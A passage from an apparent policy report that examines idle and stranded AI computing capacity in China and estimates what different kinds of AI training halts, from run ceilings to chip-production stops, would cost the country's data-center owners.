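An owner's income depends mostly on allocation, because a customer who rents a chip for a month pays for the whole month. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas (九章云极), told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models, can hardly use more than 20 percent of a GPU's capacity on a single business task. Fang compared them to someone who rents a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. DataCanvas charges by use instead of by time, so Fang has a commercial reason to stress the waste. If customers switch to paying by use, they will need fewer chips, and owners will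 bear the cost of the idle hours.

Low effective utilization is also partly normal. Chips never reach their theoretical speed during pretraining, so a fully rented center could still look half idle.

### Where the figures come from

The most quoted figure, that up to 80 percent of capacity is unused, comes from a March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, which cited the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure referred to newly built computing resources, and the article did not give the number of sites or define "unused". Many of those centers had opened only months earlier, and new data centers take years to fill, so the figure was an upper limit for the newest data centers when they were emptiest.

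By mid-2026, a broader claim from a JPMorgan report was circulating in China. It put up to 80 percent of the country's data centers at risk of being idle. Guancha objects that the figure lumps AI centers together with ordinary hosting, cloud computing and supercomputers.

In a July article about data centers backed by local governments, Reuters (2025) cited four people who estimated use at around 20 to 30 percent, but it did not specify which measure they meant. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) *The Strategist*, gives the same range for some centers in western China and compares it with Beijing's 60 percent goal. That goal is for racks, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall if the 20 to 30 percent refers to chips.

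In a third widely repeated case, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily described an AI center in an unnamed western city. According to Irene and Nick, its builders put it more than 20 kilometers outside town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Less than half its racks held servers, and those servers were less than 30 percent used, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

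This was one center of about a thousand chips, so it cannot represent the whole fleet. Even if all thousand chips were in place, running costs would exceed 11 yuan, or about $1.70, for each productive chip-hour. SemiAnalysis found that an H100, which is faster than the chips in most local centers, rented for $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts at the market's low point in October 2025. Unless the 30 million yuan included depreciation, the center was probably losing money by staying open.

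CAICT's estimate for 2025 has a clearer basis. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that China's AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours that year and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But the figure probably leaves out much of the fleet. That supply equals about 434,000 chips available around the clock, while China's capacity in the middle of that year was 788 exaflops, which would have required at least 788,000 chips even if all of them were as fast as an H100. CAICT may have counted only chips offered to outside customers, which would exclude those that Alibaba or ByteDance run for themselves.

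If 36.8 percent held for every chip, Corvino's estimate of China's total stock, which assumed 20 percent, would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.5 million.

The server maker Inspur's AI research institute puts average use at about 30 percent, close to CAICT's figure. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, contrasts both figures with a 1 percent vacancy rate in North American data centers. Vacancy measures space without a tenant, not use, so the fairer comparison is with a Chinese landlord such as GDS, which had customers for 93 percent of its space.

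The highest figure comes from the industry ministry, which put the rack-up rate (上架率) of all computing facilities at 71.4 percent at the end of June 2026, as 周 and 唐 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*. Xinhua's English version, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, called the same number the "overall utilization rate". An English reader could easily conclude that the use of Chinese computing capacity had risen from 30 to 71 percent in a year.

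| Figure | What it measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% (June 2026) | Racks with servers installed | All computing facilities, including ordinary data centers |
| 36.8% (2025) | Chip-hours used, as a share of those supplied | AI centers, probably about half the fleet or less |
| About 30% | Average use of chips | AI centers nationally, by Inspur's estimate |
| 20–30% (July 2025) | Unspecified | Estimates by four people who spoke to Reuters |
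| Under 50% and under 30% | Racks filled, and use of the installed servers | One center of about a thousand chips |
| Up to 80% unused (March 2025) | Unspecified | Newly built capacity |
| Under 20% (June 2026) | Effective use of rented chips | Typical customers, in Fang's experience |

All the 2025 figures describe a much smaller fleet than China has now. Capacity in June 2025 was 30 percent of its level at the end of September 2026. Even if every chip in the 2025 fleet had been idle and stayed idle, most of the current fleet could still be in use.

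### Why centers stood idle

Some of the unused capacity predates the AI boom. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, the industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2022) reported that data centers in western China had filled less than half their racks, although Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had been building large ones for six or seven years. Everlyn and colleagues trace today's high vacancy to the fact that the Chinese industry began by serving small tenants. American landlords, by contrast, built campuses of several hundred megawatts for a handful of very large tenants.

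According to Pan, the State Information Center found that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their CPU capacity. These are ordinary computers, so a halt on AI training would barely affect them.

The newer AI centers had different problems. Guancha reports that in 2023 and 2024 local planners expected to make money from training large models, but few built centers with anywhere near the 10,000 chips needed for pretraining. Many centers also had weak networks between their chips. Guancha estimates that a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

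郭 finds that use varies widely even among centers of similar size. The best centers with around a thousand chips, which take both training and inference work, are 60 to 85 percent used. Most state-owned and western centers of the same size reach only 25 to 45 percent and lose money year after year. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips have filled over 70 percent of their racks, but their servers are only 25 to 40 percent used. A price war has caused losses at most centers with fewer than 500 chips, apart from a few with government contracts or other reliable customers.

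The brand of chip seems to matter more. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and engineers have spent years learning it. A company that moves its models to another brand has to rewrite and test software, and may still get slower results. Switching can cost more than it saves on rent. 郭 reports that by October 2026 centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips were nearly full, while most of those with smaller brands were idle.

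Some centers also lost inference customers because of their location. The delay between some regions and Shanghai is as high as 100 milliseconds, according to 郭. That is twice CAICT's typical limit for text chat but within its limit for image generation, so a distant center with suitable chips could still do some inference work.

Many data-center owners did not know how to run a computing service. 郭 compares them to property developers who put up a building and wait for tenants. Customers increasingly want someone to tune their software, fix faults and deliver a finished result, which servers alone do not provide. Zheng suggests judging a data center by the number of days between signing a contract and reliably running the customer's first task, rather than by whether it is open.

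Speculation drew in people with even less experience. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments built without considering market needs because they expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the computing power. Some projects ran out of money before they had anything to sell. 赛格大道 reports that work on a Guangzhou computing center involving Nongshang Environment, originally a landscaping company, stopped in early 2026 after its funding fell through and shareholders did not pay in the capital they had promised.

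DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, removed much of the remaining demand for rented training clusters because companies could adapt a strong free model instead of training their own. According to Sixth Tone, the newspaper Economic Observer found that only about a tenth of the 144 companies that had registered language models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Pan was already describing a glut in October 2024, before R1 was released.

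This episode is the closest China has come to a training halt, at least among smaller developers. Most of them stopped training large models within about a year, and the data centers they had rented from did not quickly find enough inference work to replace the lost demand. A global halt could be harder on those centers because the largest developers would also stop training and compete for the same inference customers, or easier because the inference market was much bigger by the end of 2026.

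### Beijing's response in 2025

The planning commission began a nationwide assessment of computing centers in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of new projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones, according to Reuters. Developers would need a signed agreement with a buyer for the computing power, and centers would have to meet a minimum utilization rate, though Reuters' source did not give the thresholds.

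Investors and local governments were already pulling out by then. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, a period mostly before the screening, compared with 11 in 2023. State investment, however, stayed well above its 2023 level. Government procurement documents showed 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion in roughly the first half of 2025, when most of the investment was in Xinjiang, in the far west.

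Building has continued since, often on a larger scale. In July 2026 Qingyang began work on a 5.1-billion-yuan center, with a first phase of 8,860 racks for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and Jinan started a project to the same standard. The screening may have pushed local governments from many small centers toward fewer large ones, which would fit the ban on small projects. Larger clusters are easier to rent out for training, so a halt would affect them more.

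It is harder to tell whether the number of projects fell. Science and Technology Daily counted nearly 150 AI centers in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. 赛格大道 reported more than 500 in operation in June 2026 and also nearly 400 under construction or planned. In July 2026, Guancha used "more than 500" for operating and planned centers together. The June figures may include the same 400 projects twice.

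The rack-up rate of 71.4 percent reported in June 2026 suggests that China has met its goal of filling 60 percent of racks. But an owner can raise the rate by installing servers that nobody rents, and the target gives officials some reason to raise it this way.

The most ambitious response was a plan to resell spare computing through a national cloud service. Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working on it with the three state telecom carriers. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that customers would only need to specify how much computing and network capacity they wanted.

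Engineers would have to solve two problems to make that work. The project manager told Reuters that many western centers still missed the government's 20-millisecond limit on delay. The centers also use a mixture of chips, and 郭 reports that efficiency drops sharply when different brands work together. Sending each job to a single center would avoid that loss, but would not help a customer whose software was written for another brand of chip.

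Officials have made more progress on finding idle capacity than on selling it. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a real-time database covered 70 percent of national computing and showed the National Data Administration the status of each center. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that by September the industry ministry had announced coordinated nationwide monitoring and approved 17 regional nodes for connecting centers. 郭 counts 578 pools of computing connected across 31 provinces. None of these figures measures how much computing the network has sold.

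### Shortage beside surplus in 2026

Demand for computing grew quickly in 2026, mainly from inference. Liang attributes the shortage of advanced capacity to the tokens that language models and AI agents consume. An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a model repeatedly, so one request can use far more computing than an ordinary chat. Chat services have grown too. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

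Demand rose first at large operators. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130 percent, and the data-center landlords GDS and VNET signed wholesale orders for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud servers were idle.

The supply of good chips could not keep up with demand. 赛格大道 estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, against demand for at least 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. Huawei takes around 43 percent of the country's advanced production, Cambricon takes 11 percent, and more than ten smaller companies share the rest. American export controls limit imports, so some companies rent chips in Southeast Asia while racks stand empty at home.

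Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said that computing rentals rose 62 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Yicai Global. National AI capacity more than doubled between the first quarter of 2025 and the end of that year, so rentals probably grew more slowly than capacity. Xie also said that rentals made up only 5 percent of computing supply, and expected that share to reach 30 percent within three years. The growth in rentals therefore does not show that idle centers were filling up. The 62 percent may also refer to revenue, in which case higher prices account for part of it.

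Prices are better evidence of a shortage, at least for good chips. The worldwide price of one-year H100 contracts, as tracked by SemiAnalysis, rose from a low of $1.70 an hour to $2.35 by March 2026. In China, 郭 reports that buyers valued some high-end cards at 70 percent of their original price after five years. On the American second-hand market, an A100 of about the same age was worth 16 percent of its original price. Chinese prices should become easier to follow now that SMM, a Shanghai market-data company, has launched a rental price index, which it presented in November 2026.

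The shortage did not reach every center. Liang blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between owners and customers for idle lower-grade equipment. 赛格大道 describes a western computing park that had filled less than 20 percent of the racks in a new hall for 100,000 domestic chips and was losing tens of millions of yuan a year. The hall might fill later, but only if its owner can get enough chips.

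The west has about a third of the country's AI capacity and much less of its demand:

| Region | Share of AI capacity, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

The capacity shares are official, and the demand shares are market estimates that 郭 cites. Together they mean that western centers depend heavily on customers in other regions, who can buy computing elsewhere when it is plentiful. Two thirds of western capacity is not necessarily idle, though, since a cluster in Ulanqab can serve Beijing.

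郭 cites an estimate that China would need about 2,577 exaflops of high-end AI computing in 2026, and the country's official total passed that level by the end of September. Customers still lacked enough computing of the right kind, because the total includes weak chips, small clusters and centers that few companies can use.

### The part already stranded

Idle equipment is stranded only if its owner can no longer expect to earn back its cost. By late 2026, this best described equipment in centers with little-known chips, centers with fewer than 500 chips and no reliable customer, and remote centers of around a thousand chips that were intended to be rented out for training. Their equipment was losing value each year, and a shortage of better chips had not brought them enough customers.

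According to 郭, the state telecom carriers have 28 percent of the market and are profitable in AI computing overall, while public cloud companies have 25 percent and are starting to make money. Independent computing companies have 22 percent, with wide differences between them. That leaves about a quarter for local state-owned platforms. 郭 finds most of the idle capacity in this last group and among the smaller independents, so much of the loss would fall on city-owned companies that often already carry heavy debts.

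CAICT's chip-hour figures allow a rough estimate of the money spent on excess capacity. In 2025, 2.4 billion chip-hours went unused. If a healthy rental business sells 70 percent of its hours, about 1.3 billion of those were excess, equivalent to some 144,000 chips sitting idle all year. At 120,000 yuan each, those chips would have cost about 17 billion yuan. Tripling that to include servers, networks and buildings gives around 50 billion yuan, or 5 percent of the trillion yuan that officials attribute to East Data West Computing.

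That estimate could be far off in either direction. Many domestic chips cost less than 120,000 yuan, and some centers that were idle in 2025 were new and have since found customers. But CAICT's figure probably covers only part of China's computing capacity, and more centers have opened since then.

Some busy centers may also have been partly stranded. 郭 estimates that a cluster of more than 10,000 chips takes six to eight years to repay its cost, while CAICT assumes that servers last six years. An owner with an eight-year payback would not recover the full investment even if customers kept renting for the servers' whole life.

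## What each kind of halt would strand

The loss from a halt would fall mainly on chips and buildings that earn money. Its size depends on how much of their work is training and how easily owners could replace it with other work.

### The share of compute that goes to training

*中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), by the market-research firm IDC, put training at 35 percent of the workload on China's AI servers in 2024 and forecast a steady fall to about 30 percent in 2026 and 27 percent in 2028. Corvino's estimate for chips in use is lower, at 23 percent. IDC's *China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026) forecasts that inference will pass 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2027, which would leave less than 30 percent for training.

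CAICT wrote in April 2026 that more than 70 percent of demand came from training, and that inference would eventually account for a similar share. The footnote doesn't support the training figure. It cites Barclays on inference's future share, and an IDC forecast that training would use only 27.4 percent of China's AI computing in 2025.

CAICT's figure does fit the companies that build models. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company, a Chinese developer of language and video models, spent $297 million on research and development and $96 million on serving its customers. Even if its whole $69 million pay bill belonged to research, the remaining $228 million of research spending would be 70 percent of the total for non-pay research and serving customers. The ratio was similar at Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM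 models. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 2.13 billion yuan in research spending and 0.70 billion in cost of sales. Companies with hundreds of millions of users, such as ByteDance, probably use a much larger share for inference.

The chips China buys also suggest that the national share is well below half. Suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). National capacity grew by roughly 850 exaflops that year, so the average new card was only about a fifth as fast as an H100. Many of the slower cards were probably for inference.

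"Training" in these figures includes a great deal of research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the research computing budgets that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Those final runs came to 22.6 percent of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars, and final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

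If training and research together take 30 percent of busy compute, final runs would take only about 4 to 7 percent. A ceiling on single runs would directly affect that part, while a halt that also stopped the research would affect all 30 percent.

### Five classes of equipment

The table shows how each of the four halt designs would affect five classes of equipment. No official count uses these classes, and some sites belong in more than one.

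| Equipment | Run ceiling | Cluster limit | Chip stop | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle local centers with older chips | Almost no loss | Small loss; chips may have to move | Possible gain after some years | No loss |
| Large clusters rented for training | No loss at 10^26, small at 10^25, large at 10^24 | Most training tenants leave; monitored sites could gain chips | Loss at first, then higher rents | Small loss |
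| Company clusters that mix training and inference | Small loss | Moderate loss through cheaper inference | Loss at first, then higher income until chips fail | Small loss; larger under a cap on research compute |
| Leased buildings and power connections | Slower growth in orders | Large loss outside monitored sites | Small loss at first, large once chips wear out | Small loss |
| Projects under construction or announced | Delays | Loss on half-built sites that do not qualify | Largest loss, since there are no chips to install | Very small loss |

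Idle data centers would lose little rent under any kind of halt, and a halt on chip production could help them. Few customers wanted their little-known chips even during the 2026 shortage, but that could change after a few years, once better chips had worn out or become too expensive.

Clusters rented for training have the most to lose, and how much they lose depends on the ceiling. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not reduce their income, and at 10^25 developers could fill the same clusters with smaller runs. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 would have prohibited even DeepSeek's V3, so most large training tenants would have no reason to stay. Under a limit on cluster size, some large clusters in western China might become monitored sites and receive chips from small centers.

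Companies that use their own chips for both research and services, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, could move the research chips to services in days without having to find a new tenant. Their loss would come from lower prices for those services, because every other developer would be doing the same.

Landlords would lose money more slowly. A tenant with several years left on its lease has to keep paying, so a short halt might pass before many leases came up for renewal. A long ban on new chips would be much worse for landlords, because the buildings far outlast the chips.

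A halt would strand little money in announced projects because little has been spent on them. Even among the roughly 20 gigawatts with delivery dates, only part is under construction at any time because the projects are built so quickly.

### Lost training rent

A strict halt would first lead training tenants to stop renting. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax buys all its research computing from cloud providers and that Z.ai buys most of its research computing from other companies. If MiniMax spent all of the $228 million above on compute, it was renting the equivalent of about 21,000 H100s for the half-year at late-2026 Chinese prices. The real number is probably lower, because its research spending also covers data and other costs.

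In a halt, developers that rent chips would save the rent that the chips' owners lost. MiniMax reported an adjusted net loss of $293 million for the half-year, almost exactly what it spent on research. Part of the owners' loss would therefore be a transfer to model developers, and China as a whole would lose less than the owners would.

Landlords outside China would also lose rent, for example where a Chinese developer trains its models in Malaysia. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, by ChinaTalk's count, and Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-center space that the largest companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts.

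### Moving chips from training to inference

A halt would mostly free the chips that are easiest to use for something else. The best guess in Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese laboratories use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Most of the freed chips would therefore be from Nvidia, with plenty of memory and software that customers already know.

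That would help the owners of training clusters and hurt the owners of domestic chips. Customers who settled for Ascend servers because Nvidia's were unavailable could switch to Nvidia, which would take little work for companies whose software was first written for Nvidia chips.

Where the freed chips are Chinese, memory is the main limit. Z.ai runs inference on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and says their memory capacity and bandwidth were its main technical constraint, particularly for prompts of up to a million tokens. Its engineers wrote a dedicated inference engine that does extra calculation so that the chips move less data. It also uses separate groups of chips for processing images, reading the prompt and writing the answer, because these stages need different amounts of memory and speed. Performance on the same hardware tripled, and the cost per token in coding work became comparable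 to that of mainstream imported GPUs.

Z.ai's experience shows that conversion can work on domestic chips, but it took a company with its own model, its own engineers and enormous traffic. A city-owned center with a thousand chips has none of these. It would have to rent its chips to a company like Z.ai or pay someone to do the engineering.

The fast network inside a training cluster is harder to reuse. Serving a very large model uses some of it, since the chips that read the prompt pass their results to the chips that write the answer. But customers who rent eight chips at a time won't pay extra for connections among 10,000. An owner who converts the cluster would probably never recover the cost of the network.

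Training can also run all night, while demand for inference follows the working day. Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager, told Yicai Global that Chinese computing capacity is tight at peak hours and idle off-peak, with no time-of-use prices to even out demand. If a converted cluster had customers only in the daytime, its owner would sell fewer hours from the same chips. Lower night rates could attract work that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk.

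Distance matters less, since even Qingyang is close enough to Shanghai for text chat when the network route is good. These limits suggest that most training chips could do inference but would earn less from it. The clusters with the poorest prospects are remote, use domestic chips, and have owners who relied on one or two training tenants.

### The shortage as a test

Late 2026 is a good time to look for new inference customers. The monthly rent of an H100 server in the Beijing region rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网 (2026), in *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升*. A server has eight chips, so the November rent is about 16 yuan, or $2.45, per chip-hour. Nvidia told investors that companies also paid up to twice the old price to renew multi-year leases on the chip generation that includes the H100, according to 张 (2026), in *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*.

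Users noticed the shortage too. *GPU租赁价走高！算力租赁概念密集涨停* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that news of DeepSeek reaching its usage limit became a trending topic in China in November. Extra supply was hard to find abroad. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

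A halt that freed 30 percent of busy compute would raise the capacity available for inference by 43 percent (0.30 ÷ 0.70). How quickly customers would use the added capacity depends on which figures are right. 中财网 summarizes research notes that put growth at 417 percent a year for Chinese demand and 128 percent for supply. At 417 percent a year, demand would grow by 43 percent in under three months. But these notes recommend shares in computing-rental companies, and token counts show slower growth. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, and the latest count in the same article is 175 trillion, a rise of 25 percent. If that rise took most of the year, demand would need about a year to absorb the freed chips. Tokens are an imperfect measure, because a token from a larger model takes more computing.

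Prices also suggest that the market expects the shortage to ease. Between May and November, the spot rent of Nvidia's B200 rose 28 percent, while the price rose 22 percent for a 12-month contract and only 14 percent for a 24-month contract, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents for the older H100 and A100 rose much less. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers in late November. The surplus shows how fast the market can change, though it was not specific to China, where export controls keep out much of the world's supply.

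If the halt began under conditions like these, chips freed from training would therefore probably be back in use within a year. Many of the chips would have stood idle in 2025, when model developers had just stopped training and inference demand was much smaller. IDC warned early that year that companies moving from training their own models to inference could end up with surplus compute.

### The fall in rents

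Owners would lose money even if every freed chip were rented out, because the extra supply would push rents down. Let *s* be the share of busy compute that a halt stops, *n* the share of the freed chips left without inference work, and *e* the approximate percentage by which inference use rises when its price falls 1 percent.

Before the halt, inference uses 1 − *s* of the busy chips. Afterward, 1 − *ns* of them are available for it. Rents fall until customers want all of that capacity, so the new rent is the old one multiplied by ((1 − s) / (1 − ns))^(1/e). Multiplying by the number of chips at work gives the owners' total income:

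Income with a halt ÷ income without one = (1 − s)^(1/e) × (1 − ns)^(1 − 1/e)

When *e* is 1, the second factor disappears and owners as a group lose exactly the training share. Customers then spend the same total on inference whatever the price, so conversion only changes which owners receive the money. Conversion reduces the total loss only when *e* is above 1.

There is some reason to think that *e* is greater than 1. IDC attributes the growth in computing demand after DeepSeek's efficient models to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper use of a resource raises total consumption. This happens only if use rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. But new users were also arriving for other reasons, so the growth in demand is not enough to determine *e*.

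Even if rents kept rising during a halt, owners would still have a loss attributable to it, because rents would have risen further without it.

### New buildings and old chips

Lower rents would make new data centers less attractive, and a halt would give the largest customers another reason to cut back. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, and all three had negative free cash flow, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Landlords already compete hard on price, so fewer orders would affect rents on their existing halls as well as their plans for new ones. Construction firms and equipment makers would also lose sales.

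Old chips might also hold their value for longer. The renewals Nvidia described were for chips from a generation launched in 2022. Under a chip stop, this benefit could outweigh the rent lost from training.

### A rough estimate of the loss

There appears to be no published estimate of what a halt would cost China's data-center owners, so the one below is this report's own. It assumes a halt that stops all training and research but leaves inference unrestricted and lets factories keep making chips. Such a halt is stricter than any of the proposed caps on training runs, so the figures overstate the cost of most halt designs.

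China had about 2.6 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. Suppose that 1.5 million of them earn income. This is far above Corvino's figure of 558,000 in actual use, because a rented chip earns rent even when idle and because the fleet has grown since. Suppose also that each earns 100,000 yuan a year, roughly June's rent for an H100 in the Beijing region. November's rent was almost 50% higher, but many Chinese chips rent for less, and all of them will earn less as they age.

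The fleet would then earn 150 billion yuan a year. Electricity and other running costs would take about 20 billion, judging by the estimated power bill of Huawei's Horinger campus. Most of the chips are less than two years old, so the fleet has five years left and would be worth about 650 billion yuan without a halt.

中财网 gives a much larger figure for yearly income, putting the Chinese market for rented computing at 260 billion yuan in 2026. Earning that much at June's rent would require 2.7 million H100s rented all year, more than the country has, so the figure probably includes other services.

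Construction, power and cooling cost roughly 32 million yuan per megawatt, based on the city of Xuchang's cloud center. If 4 gigawatts are under construction and half paid for, owners have spent about 64 billion yuan on unfinished buildings. Their assumed losses in the three cases are 5, 25 and 50 percent of that amount.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy compute that stops (*s*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
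| Freed chips with no inference work (*n*) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Response of demand to price (*e*) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Length of halt | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Fall in owners' income | 11% | 23% | 50% |
| Lost income, billion yuan | 17 | 104 | 375 |
| Loss on unfinished buildings, billion yuan | 3 | 16 | 32 |
| **Attributable loss, billion yuan** | **20** | **120** | **about 410** |
| Share of the value of fleet and buildings | 3% | 17% | 57% |

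The middle estimate is a little less than Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested in total in the second quarter of 2026. The high estimate would be a severe loss, but it holds only if training and research take up half of the compute in use, the halt lasts for the rest of the chips' lives, and inference customers spend no more in total when prices fall.

In the middle case, rents fall by 17 percent. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the Beijing region would drop from 96,000 yuan to about 80,000. That is still well above June's level, but the drop would eliminate the profit of a company that sublets equipment on a 12 percent margin.

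In the middle case, about half of the lost income, 18 billion yuan a year, would fall on chips that were already doing inference when the halt began. Their owners would never have had training customers, but they would have to match the lower prices of owners who had lost theirs. Another 11 billion yuan a year would fall on clusters that found no new work. A remote training cluster could lose all its income, although the average owner would lose less than a quarter.

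### What changes the result most

The next table changes one assumption of the middle case at a time and shows the income lost from chips, but not from buildings, over the whole halt.

| Assumption changed | Lost income, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| None (middle case) | 104 |
| Training and research take 20% or 50% of busy compute | 69 or 179 |
| Halt lasts one year or five | 35 or 174 |
| Response of demand to price is 2 or 1 | 88 or 135 |
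| All freed chips find work, or half do | 95 or 114 |
| Factories stop making AI chips | Gain of about 90 |

A ban on new chips has the largest effect, and it turns the owners' loss into a gain after the first year. The calculation assumes that the number of chips in service would otherwise grow by half each year. Without that growth, inference customers would have to compete for the existing chips. Owners would lose about 16 billion yuan in the first year, then gain 25 billion in the second and 80 billion in the third.

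The growth assumption is uncertain. 张 reports that the research firm TrendForce expected shipments of high-end AI chips in China to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026, and that would make the gain larger. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. If the Chinese fleet grew by only 20 percent a year, owners would lose about 32 billion yuan over the three years under a ban on new chips.

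Any gain to owners would come at chipmakers' expense. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had sales of 3.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and accounts for about 11 percent of China's advanced chip production. If other companies' sales are proportional to their production, Chinese AI chips bring in roughly 130 billion yuan a year. Cambricon's profit in the first three quarters was 39 percent of its sales. At that margin, the industry would lose about 150 billion yuan of profit over three years, more than the owners would gain. Most of Cambricon's rivals earn far less, so the real loss is probably much lower. Owners of unfinished AI halls would also have nothing to put in them.

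Among halts that let chipmaking continue, the length matters more than the training share, unless CAICT's figure of 70 percent for that share is right. At 70 percent, the loss in the middle case would be about 260 billion yuan. The estimated loss is also proportional to the number of chips assumed to earn income, so assuming 750,000 instead of 1.5 million would halve it.

A run ceiling would cost much less than any of these figures. If it stopped all final training runs, which use about 5 percent of busy compute, and nothing else, owners would lose around 6 billion yuan a year, or less if developers used the chips for smaller runs. Pacing would also usually cost little, unless it capped research computing.

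### Two objections

A halt would strand little in the idle centers, because the 1.1 million H100-equivalents without income are already valued at zero in the estimate above. It would still strand value in the rest of the fleet, since the other 1.5 million have customers or do their owners' own work.

Some of the idle capacity would also have found customers without a halt. If half of it had been about to fill, the middle case's lost income would rise from 104 billion to about 142 billion yuan. A halt could empty centers that have only recently filled. A company that turned to a small domestic-chip center because Nvidia's chips were sold out would be among the first to leave when operators of training clusters began looking for inference customers. Provinces could therefore see losses at centers that were idle in 2025 and busy in 2026.

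The opposite objection is that a halt would strand everything, because investors built for frontier AI and would not have spent the money if they had expected models to stop improving. Z.ai's results partly support this. The company says each sharp rise in its revenue came after its models improved. Its average price for model access doubled in 2026 while use rose more than 40-fold. If customers pay mainly for better models, a freeze would reduce demand for inference as well as training.

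Some of that reduction is likely, and it would add to the loss. If inference demand were a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been, lost income in the middle case would rise from 104 billion to about 152 billion yuan. If demand were halved, the loss would be about 230 billion yuan.

Stranding the whole fleet would take a far larger drop in demand. Owners would keep their chips running as long as the rent covered running costs, which are about 13 percent of income in this estimate. On the middle assumptions, inference demand would have to be more than 90 percent lower before the average rent failed to cover those costs. Companies already use current models for coding, customer service and office work, and a halt on training new ones would give them no reason to stop. In early 2025, before most of the fleet existed, IDC forecast 2,782 exaflops of Chinese AI computing by 2028, with 73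 percent of the workload in inference. China had nearly reached that capacity by September 2026, two years early. Owners who built ahead of the market in this way could lose money even without a halt, and a halt would account only for the extra losses.

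## Provincial interests and how they reach Beijing

Losses of 120 billion yuan, the middle estimate, would affect Beijing's decision only if the people who bore them could influence it. China's provincial governments have no vote on a treaty and cannot openly oppose the central leadership, but they have other ways to shape policy, which political scientists have studied since the 1980s.

### How provinces bargain

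*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, began the standard account. It traced decisions on the Three Gorges dam, offshore oil and coal in Shanxi province. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so neither can give the other orders. The backers of a big project therefore needed the consent of many agencies, and sometimes spent years trading favors and revising their plans to get it. Lieberthal later called this system "fragmented authoritarianism". The top leaders can impose a decision on anyone, but they cannot attend to everything, and authority below them is divided.

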